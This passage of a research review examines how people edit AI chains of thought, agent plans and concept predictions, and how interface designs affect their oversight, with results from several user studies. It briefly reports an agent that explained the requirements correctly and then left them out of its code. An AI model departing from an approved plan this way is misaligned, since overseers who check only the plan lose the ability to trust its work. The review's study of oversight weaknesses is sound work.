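where p is how likely the person thinks it is that the answer is right, and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of a right answer scores 0.01, and someone who is 90% sure of a wrong one scores 0.81. Lower average scores are better, so people can't improve theirs just by becoming more confident.

The researchers will also compare edits with ordinary follow-up messages. They will generate each continuation several times, because a model's answer can change by chance even without an edit. They will check whether the requested change happens, whether deleted content comes back, and whether the model still meets the user's other requirements. They propose a further comparison with a simpler editor that lacks the links between cards.

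This design would test whether people judge answers well and whether the model follows their edits. The researchers haven't yet chosen a sample size and intend to run a pilot first.

### Editing a plan before the agent acts

The most detailed evidence about real users' edits comes from the experiment by He and colleagues that included the currency errand. They recruited 347 people online and analysed results from 248 after exclusions. The experiment varied whether people could edit the agent's plan and whether they could supervise the agent as it carried the plan out. Supervisors saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, comment on it or specify a different one.

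Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people, and everyone worked on the same six errands. Three of the original plans had faults and three were perfect. Participants earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

The researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole request with all the necessary details. The currency plan scored only 2 because it put two trades in one step.

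| Errand | Original plan | Edited by people who didn't supervise | Edited by people who also supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Editing significantly improved the currency plan, made no significant difference to the credit card plan, and significantly worsened the other four. The plans that started out perfect could only stay the same or get worse, but the television plan was imperfect and still got worse.

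Both groups of editors had the same tools, so the differences between them may be due to chance. Or supervising earlier errands may have taught people how the agent turned plans into actions, and so helped them edit later plans.

The researchers then checked how often the agent achieved the right result.

| Errand | No involvement | Supervised only | Edited only | Edited and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
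| Two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The agent completed both currency trades only when people could edit the plan, and then only about 11% of the time. Nearly nine in ten people therefore missed the fault in the plan or failed to fix it. On the alarm errand, where the plan was good, the success rate fell from about 92% to 78% when people could edit, a loss at least as large as the gain on the currency errand. Over all six errands, the differences between the groups weren't significant.

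Supervision made a clear difference only to the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervisors could see and change this choice, and the success rate rose from under 5% to over 22%, though most supervised trips still went wrong.

### Why good plans got worse

In this experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit the plans changed at least one. They used the buttons provided to delete steps 394 times, add steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Splitting was the right repair for the currency plan, but people used it least of these three edits.

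The editing controls may have caused some of the damage. Deleting a step also deleted all the smaller steps under it, and participants asked for an "undo" function. Some people found the plans far too detailed, which would have tempted them to remove things the agent needed. The study may slightly understate the average harm, because the researchers excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans.

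Other participants hardly looked for faults. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Appearance was a poor guide to quality, since all the plans were neatly numbered and covered most of the request. Among people who couldn't edit, the share who said they trusted a flawed plan ranged from 79% to 97% across the groups and the three flawed plans.

He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical, much as debugging does, but it didn't improve calibrated trust. On the alarm errand, calibrated trust fell significantly, from about 96% to 85%. Some people may have spoiled the plan and then trusted it, which would be overtrust in their own work, or some may have left the plan intact but started to doubt it. The published averages don't separate these cases.

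But the editors were significantly less confident about the planning stage than people who couldn't edit, and they reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. With Hippo, by contrast, confidence rose. Hippo's users were adding facts about their own lives, which they were better placed than the model to get right, whereas people editing a plan had to guess how the agent would interpret each step.

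The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its success rates are out of date. It failed on about a third of the errands even when the plan was perfect, usually because it got a detail wrong or couldn't produce a valid action. The only plan that people improved, the currency plan, also had a fault that many agents wouldn't have today. An agent that can take several actions in one step could have made both trades without any editing.

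People's behaviour is more likely to carry over to newer agents. They may still trust a plan that looks tidy but contains a fault, and still tinker with a good one. If they do, their edits will do more harm as agents write better plans.

### People and newer agents

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested editable plans with a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built a "Plan Mode" for an agent that creates and analyses spreadsheets. In this mode, the agent asks questions about the task, then writes a plan of up to seven short steps. Users can rewrite, add, remove or reorder the steps, and can run part of the plan before deciding whether to continue.

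In February 2026, 24 spreadsheet users each did one task with Plan Mode and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. For example, some drew up a household budget and a personal schedule. With Plan Mode:

- They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions.
- Ten people changed the first plan, either in the chat or by editing it.
- Six ran only part of the plan at first.
- Two edited the plan directly.
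- Fourteen praised the ability to edit or rearrange it.

Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action". Participants preferred Plan Mode on nearly all the questions about creativity and collaboration, but the spreadsheets were much the same with or without it. Nearly everyone was satisfied with the result either way (22 people with Plan Mode and 23 without). The training may partly explain the preference, since the researchers demonstrated Plan Mode's special features but had no equivalents to show for the other agent.

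These users behaved much like Hippo's. They readily answered questions but seldom edited anything unprompted. Relying on the agent's questions limits oversight, because the agent chooses what to ask and may never ask about something it is confidently wrong about. Kumar and colleagues suggest that automation bias could make this worse, since people who answer the agent's questions and leave its plan alone let it decide what is important.

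With Plan Mode, people also asked for fewer changes after seeing the finished work. At that stage they stated 14% of their requirements, compared with 41% without Plan Mode. Perhaps the agent had already understood what they wanted, or perhaps approving a plan made people less inclined to check the result. The similar spreadsheets fit the first explanation, but the tasks were matters of taste, so the researchers couldn't count missed errors.

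Programmers have more objective faults to look for. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 people with software experience review plans for new features in a bookmark manager. Half worked with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, and half with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Each person used the agent's own planning mode for one feature and Waypoint for the other. Waypoint let them edit the plan, comment on any passage, reject an assumption, or add a test that the finished code had to pass.

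With Waypoint, more of the participants' requests were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. Participants also took longer, felt more in control and were more willing to accept the agent's planned work. Their greater attention to the software's behaviour is a promising sign, but their willingness to accept the work is harder to interpret because they approved the plans without seeing the resulting code.

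People may not review plans carefully at work. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without careful review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could undo it later. One of them estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes.

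Another practitioner barely reviewed the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". This is risky because an agent can depart from a plan. One interviewee had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code. Someone who checks only the plan will miss such failures, however well they edited it.

Plan quality still matters for coding agents. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 attempts at programming tasks, in which suitable plans helped agents resolve more problems, but poor plans were worse than no plan. A careless edit can therefore still hurt an agent's performance.

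### Trust in agents that people can steer

Two other studies from 2026 found increases in trust. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, 13 people refined plans for a team of agents, either by hand or with help from a language model. The plans were slightly better with the basic editing tools than with the more advanced ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. Most participants inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it, while three ran it early and edited it in response to the failures.

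As the session went on, participants trusted the model-assisted editing tools more and checked the plans less rigorously, a pattern the researchers call a "trust-fatigue paradox". This could mean that editing breeds overtrust, but tired people also check less. Separating the two causes would require a comparison group that worked for just as long but couldn't edit.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) reports a study of 37 people supervising agents that operate a computer through its screen. Average trust was 4.36 when people supervised the agent through conversation and 5.54 when they used a control console. Trust was higher with the console for 21 people and lower for seven. People's sense that they could recover from problems was also higher with the console, at 5.56 compared with 4.63.

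This effect is much clearer than in the experiment by He and colleagues, where involvement had no significant effect on trust scores. One possible reason is that people trust an agent more if they can correct its mistakes. That could be sensible, since a mistake does less harm if someone can reverse it, though they have to notice it first.

### What products let people change

Plan modes are now common in programming tools. Kumar and colleagues surveyed several products in June 2026, and Felder and colleagues describe others:

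- Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Cline and Microsoft's VS Code can all draw up a plan for the user to review before the agent changes any code.
- Cursor and VS Code keep the plan on display, but most such tools don't let users edit it in place. People usually ask for changes in the chat instead.
- Microsoft has added Plan Mode to Excel Copilot, based on the prototype that Kumar and colleagues tested.
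- Claude for Excel can ask questions and set out a plan, but only when the agent decides to, and the plan doesn't stay on display.

In June 2026, most popular tools with plan modes had no button for running only the first few steps of a plan, though users could interrupt an agent while it worked.

Access to the chain of thought is more limited, since the leading American companies show only summaries. Conklin and North note that developers can obtain the reasoning text of three Chinese models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3, but editing that text may not work. Kimi K3 requires developers to send its earlier messages back complete, including the reasoning. DeepSeek's model ignores earlier reasoning unless the developer has given it tools, so without tools, editing an old chain has no effect.

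Figures on how people use these features at work are scarce. Felder and colleagues cite one from HULA, a coding agent that needs an engineer's approval before it carries out a plan. Engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. This could mean that most plans were good or that engineers approved them too easily. One practitioner interviewed for Waypoint said repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

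Felder and colleagues also cite research that followed developers over time. As developers dealt with more code changes by agents, they approved more and left fewer comments on individual lines. They may have learned that the agents' work was usually sound, or they may have stopped looking closely.

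## Which designs help people make the right corrections?

People who edit a system's reasoning often miss its errors, accept whatever looks tidy, change steps that were already right, and can't tell what their changes did. Designers have proposed remedies for each of these problems. Some have done well in tests with people, but the participants usually had to judge an answer rather than correct it. In other tests, software simulated the person.

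### Making errors easier to find

A chain of thought usually appears as a block of text, so readers have to remember what each number stands for while they check the next step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* tests whether a different layout helps. The researchers took solutions to school maths problems, each with four to seven steps, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet present them in four formats:

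- Ordinary text showed the whole solution at once.
- Interactive text showed one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The problem and a summary of its figures stayed on the screen, and each quantity kept the same colour throughout.
- Interactive code turned each step into a line of simplified program code that the reader could step through.
- An interactive graph showed the quantities as boxes, joined by lines that represented the calculations.

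The researchers analysed results from 125 students, who each checked ten solutions in one format. Nine of the ten contained an error, each of a different kind, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Students said whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Located the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
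| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than ordinary text for judging solutions and locating errors. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper gives the same overall test statistic (13.12) for judgements, locations and times, which is probably a reporting error, but the separate comparisons between formats have different values.

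The percentages for locating errors are stronger evidence than the percentages for judging solutions. A student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, which is better than any of the groups did, but would still have had to identify the step containing the error.

Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment could provide little evidence about false alarms. False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most steps are right and a format that makes people suspicious of everything could lead to many harmful edits.

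The interactive formats also changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the colours, the summary or the buttons helped. The summary gave students a list of figures to check each step against. In ordinary use, a model that misreads the question could repeat the mistake in the summary.

None of the students edited anything. Someone who finds a mistake in a school maths problem can probably fix it, but finding a doubtful step in a legal argument is much easier than knowing what should replace it.

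### Making people think before they accept

A clearer layout doesn't help someone who isn't checking. Cognitive forcing interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think as they decide. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

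Some designs showed people the suggestion immediately, with or without a note of the system's confidence. The forcing designs required people to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The researchers analysed results from 199 people, most of whom used two different designs.

| | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
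| Chose the wrong ingredient the AI suggested removing | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Trust in the suggestions, from 1 to 5 | 3.91 | 3.72 | – |
| Would like to use the system frequently, from 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.62 | 3.13 |
| Found the system complex, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.19 |

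Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve. We can infer from the figures that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. So they caught more of the AI's errors but followed less of its good advice. That could be worthwhile where errors do serious harm.

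Forcing also reduced overreliance only in the choice of which ingredient to remove. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, people followed 26% of wrong suggestions with forcing and 30% without it, but the difference wasn't significant.

Users were less dissatisfied with the forcing designs than the paper's abstract suggests. They found these designs significantly more complex, but their trust in the system and their wish to use it were not significantly lower. However, people who trusted or liked the system less tended to perform better when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings might therefore reject the one that helps people catch the most errors.

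Buçinca and colleagues also found that, among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share of completely correct decisions when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. Both groups became better at choosing which ingredient to remove, so their benefits differed only in the harder part of the task.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait. The hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues showed that a persuasive explanation can still sway people who answer first.

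### Questioning an agent's plan

Cognitive forcing can also involve asking people questions about a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan by GPT-4o and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which also appeared in the draft.

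After a first look, some participants picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Others picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and the rest only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers checked this feedback for mentions of the planted faults.

People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed". According to the abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the comparison with the "Proceed" group doesn't establish any reduction.

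A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result more confusing. In it, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. The adjustment exactly reverses the original ranking of the four groups. It also reverses the ranking of the tasks, so that faulty drafts appear easier to judge than sound ones.

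A likely explanation is that the analysis predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions question roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback, which would be good evidence that it helps. Until the researchers confirm which one the analysis predicted, the experiment can't show whether the question helps or harms.

The uneven group sizes are another reason for caution. The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, but 60 people finished in the group with no question and only 45 in the group with the assumptions question. If more people gave up in the second group, those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

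The questions didn't significantly increase mental effort. People found the "what if" question more helpful, although it did worse. A question about an existing step also can't point directly to a missing one, so someone can give a thoughtful answer about step 5 without noticing that the plan needs a step 6.

Ghosh and colleagues didn't let people edit the plans, so it is unknown whether such questions lead to better edits. Their results suggest that the choice of question matters, and that a developer who adds one should compare it with having no question.

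### Choosing which steps to ask about

Hippo's users readily answered its questions but rarely changed anything else, so the questions a system asks matter a great deal. Nobody will check all 112 concepts for each bird. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts in their model to limit the mental load on participants.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing which concepts to check. The simplest useful rule is to start with the concept the model is least sure about. Another rule also considers how much the user's answer would affect the result. Each concept i gets the score

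s_i = (1 − c_i) · D(y if absent ‖ y) + c_i · D(y if present ‖ y)

where c_i is the model's probability that the concept is present, and y is its current prediction. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new set of probabilities is from the old one. For a verdict with two possible outcomes, where the probability of fraud changes from q to p, it is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

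The score is therefore the change in the prediction that the system expects, on average, from asking about that concept.

In this invented example, a model estimates the probability that an email is fraudulent by multiplying each concept's probability by a weight and adding the results. The total for this email is 0, so the probability of fraud is 50%.

| Concept | Probability that it is present | Weight | Fraud if the user says "absent" | Fraud if the user says "present" | Score |
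|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 0.60 | 3.0 | 14% | 77% | 0.205 |
| Reply request | 0.50 | 0.2 | 48% | 52% | 0.001 |
| Operational tone | 0.95 | −2.0 | 87% | 48% | 0.017 |

For time pressure, the two divergences are 0.285 and 0.152, so the score is 0.4 × 0.285 + 0.6 × 0.152 = 0.205. The system asks about time pressure first. A rule based only on uncertainty would start with the reply request, although the answer would hardly affect the verdict.

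The example also shows that these rules are poor at finding confident mistakes, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch. If the model is wrong about the operational tone, correcting it would raise the probability of fraud from 50% to 87%, the largest change towards fraud in the table. But the concept gets a low score because the model is 95% confident in its prediction.

On the bird pictures, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the number of wrong answers, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain ones. On pictures of skin conditions, the rule based on expected change did best, though its advantage over random choice was smaller. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also supports using uncertainty, reporting that it reliably identifies the concepts most vulnerable to errors in the training labels.

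Shin and colleagues simulated perfect corrections instead of testing their rules on people. A person might also struggle with the concepts the model is most uncertain about, because the user can't see a hidden wing either.

### Asking only people who are likely to be right

When people make mistakes, asking them about more concepts can be worse than asking about fewer. *Measuring What Matters* shows this with pictures of invented robots and a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. The table shows how accurately a standard concept bottleneck model identified the type of robot.

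| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect corrections | Expert who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The expert helped most by correcting only the concept most likely to change the answer. This makes sense because if a model is right about a concept 95% of the time, an expert who is right less often makes that concept less accurate by replacing the model's value.

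The expert's average accuracy isn't enough to predict the benefit, either. The researchers had a language model correct the concepts. Like the simulated expert, it was right about 80% of the time, but it achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert. It did no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

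Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed a model that learns when to ask. For each concept, and for the final answer, it can either give its own prediction or defer to a person. A mistake costs 1, whoever makes it, and asking costs an extra amount λ. The best policy is therefore to ask when

λ + P(the person is wrong) < P(the model is wrong)

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bird's wing colour, and λ is 0.1. If people are wrong about such pictures 10% of the time, their error rate plus λ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so the model should ask a person. If people are wrong 25% of the time, the sum is 0.35, so the model should rely on its own prediction even though the person is slightly more accurate.

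To learn this, the model needs training examples that include people's answers as well as the correct ones. It can then learn, for example, that people judge wing colour well but beak shape poorly.

In one example, the model was identifying a sparrow in a photograph and deferred to a person on only five of its 112 concepts. Those five were hard to see because grass partly covered the bird's underside and its back was barely visible. The person's answers led the model to name the right species instead of the wrong one.

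For the bird pictures, Pugnana and colleagues generated fallible answers about the concepts from the uncertainty that annotators had recorded. Overall, a model that could ask about concepts then identified the species correctly about as often as one that could defer only on the species. The researchers conclude that deferring on concepts has no advantage when people may be wrong about them.

Letting the model defer to people on both the concepts and the final answer had a clearer benefit on a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, in a test that assumed people's answers about concepts were always right. With no penalty for asking, accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 91.9% when the model could defer only on the final answer and 90.7% when it could defer only on the concepts.

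The human answers in these tests were simulated or came from existing datasets, and people may respond differently when answering a model's questions live. The design also assumes that the person's strengths stay the same. *DeCoDe* (2025), which describes a related system, warns that people aren't always a safe fallback because their performance varies with their expertise, way of thinking and familiarity with the task.

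Deferring also gives up some oversight. If the model selects which concepts people check, they will never catch an error in the others. One possible safeguard is to add a few randomly chosen concepts to the ones people check. This would take some time, but would show how often the model is wrong about concepts it doesn't select.

### Showing what an edit changed

The evidence so far is mixed on whether immediate feedback prevents harmful edits. The EluciDebug experiment compared the whole program with labelling alone, so it doesn't show how much the arrows or the undo button contributed. In YourNews, seeing results immediately didn't stop people from making their profiles worse.

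How much feedback helps depends on what it measures. Users in the film-review study raised the score on their screens but did not improve the classifier's performance on new reviews. A better display might also score the classifier on a second set of reviews, which the software never uses to suggest edits, and warn users when only the first score is rising. The display would have to show the second score rarely, or users would start fitting their edits to it as well.

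For edits that affect only one answer, a concept bottleneck model could show how far the edit moved the probability as well as whether it changed the verdict. In the earlier email example where the click left the verdict at "legitimate", the user would have seen the probability of fraud rise from 14% to 49%.

This could also encourage people to keep changing concepts until they get the verdict they want, as some of the blackjack players may have done. Asking people for their own answer first would at least record what they thought before editing.

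Conklin and North plan to generate each continuation several times to separate the effect of an edit from chance. An editing tool could do the same for its users by running the question repeatedly with the original chain and with the edited one. If the model subtracts the windows in one run out of ten before the edit and nine out of ten afterwards, the edit has probably worked. An increase from four runs to five would give the user little reason to think so. Testing each edit this way would take many more runs, so it may be practical only for important decisions.

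The software could also warn the user if the model silently drops the correction later in its reasoning. This would still let the model discard a bad edit, whereas an external tool that always applies the edit would carry out the user's mistakes too.

The people who edited agents' plans asked for an undo button, which is a simpler improvement. But undo helps only people who realise they have made a mistake, and it can't reverse a payment the agent has already made. A preview that lists everything a deletion will remove could also prevent some accidents.

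Researchers have not tested any of these measures separately on people who edit a system's reasoning. A fair test would give all participants the same editing tools, add one kind of feedback for half of the participants, and count both the errors they fix and the correct answers they make wrong.

Even correct edits can make a model less accurate, and developers need to find these cases before anyone uses the system. In *Measuring What Matters*, a model trained on concept labels from another AI system was 71.9% accurate before any edits. Correct edits to one concept per robot lowered this to 60.8%, and correct edits to every concept lowered it to 53.6%.

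The reason is leakage, meaning the concept values carry information that their names don't describe. For example, the predictor may have learned to treat 0.7 differently from 0.9, although both mean "present". When a user confirms that the concept is present, the value becomes 1 and that information is lost.

The researchers tested this explanation by rounding each of the model's own values to 0 or 1, which didn't change which concepts were marked present or absent. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. Developers can run the same check without recruiting participants, and if rounding alone makes the answers much worse, they should fix the model before letting users edit its values.
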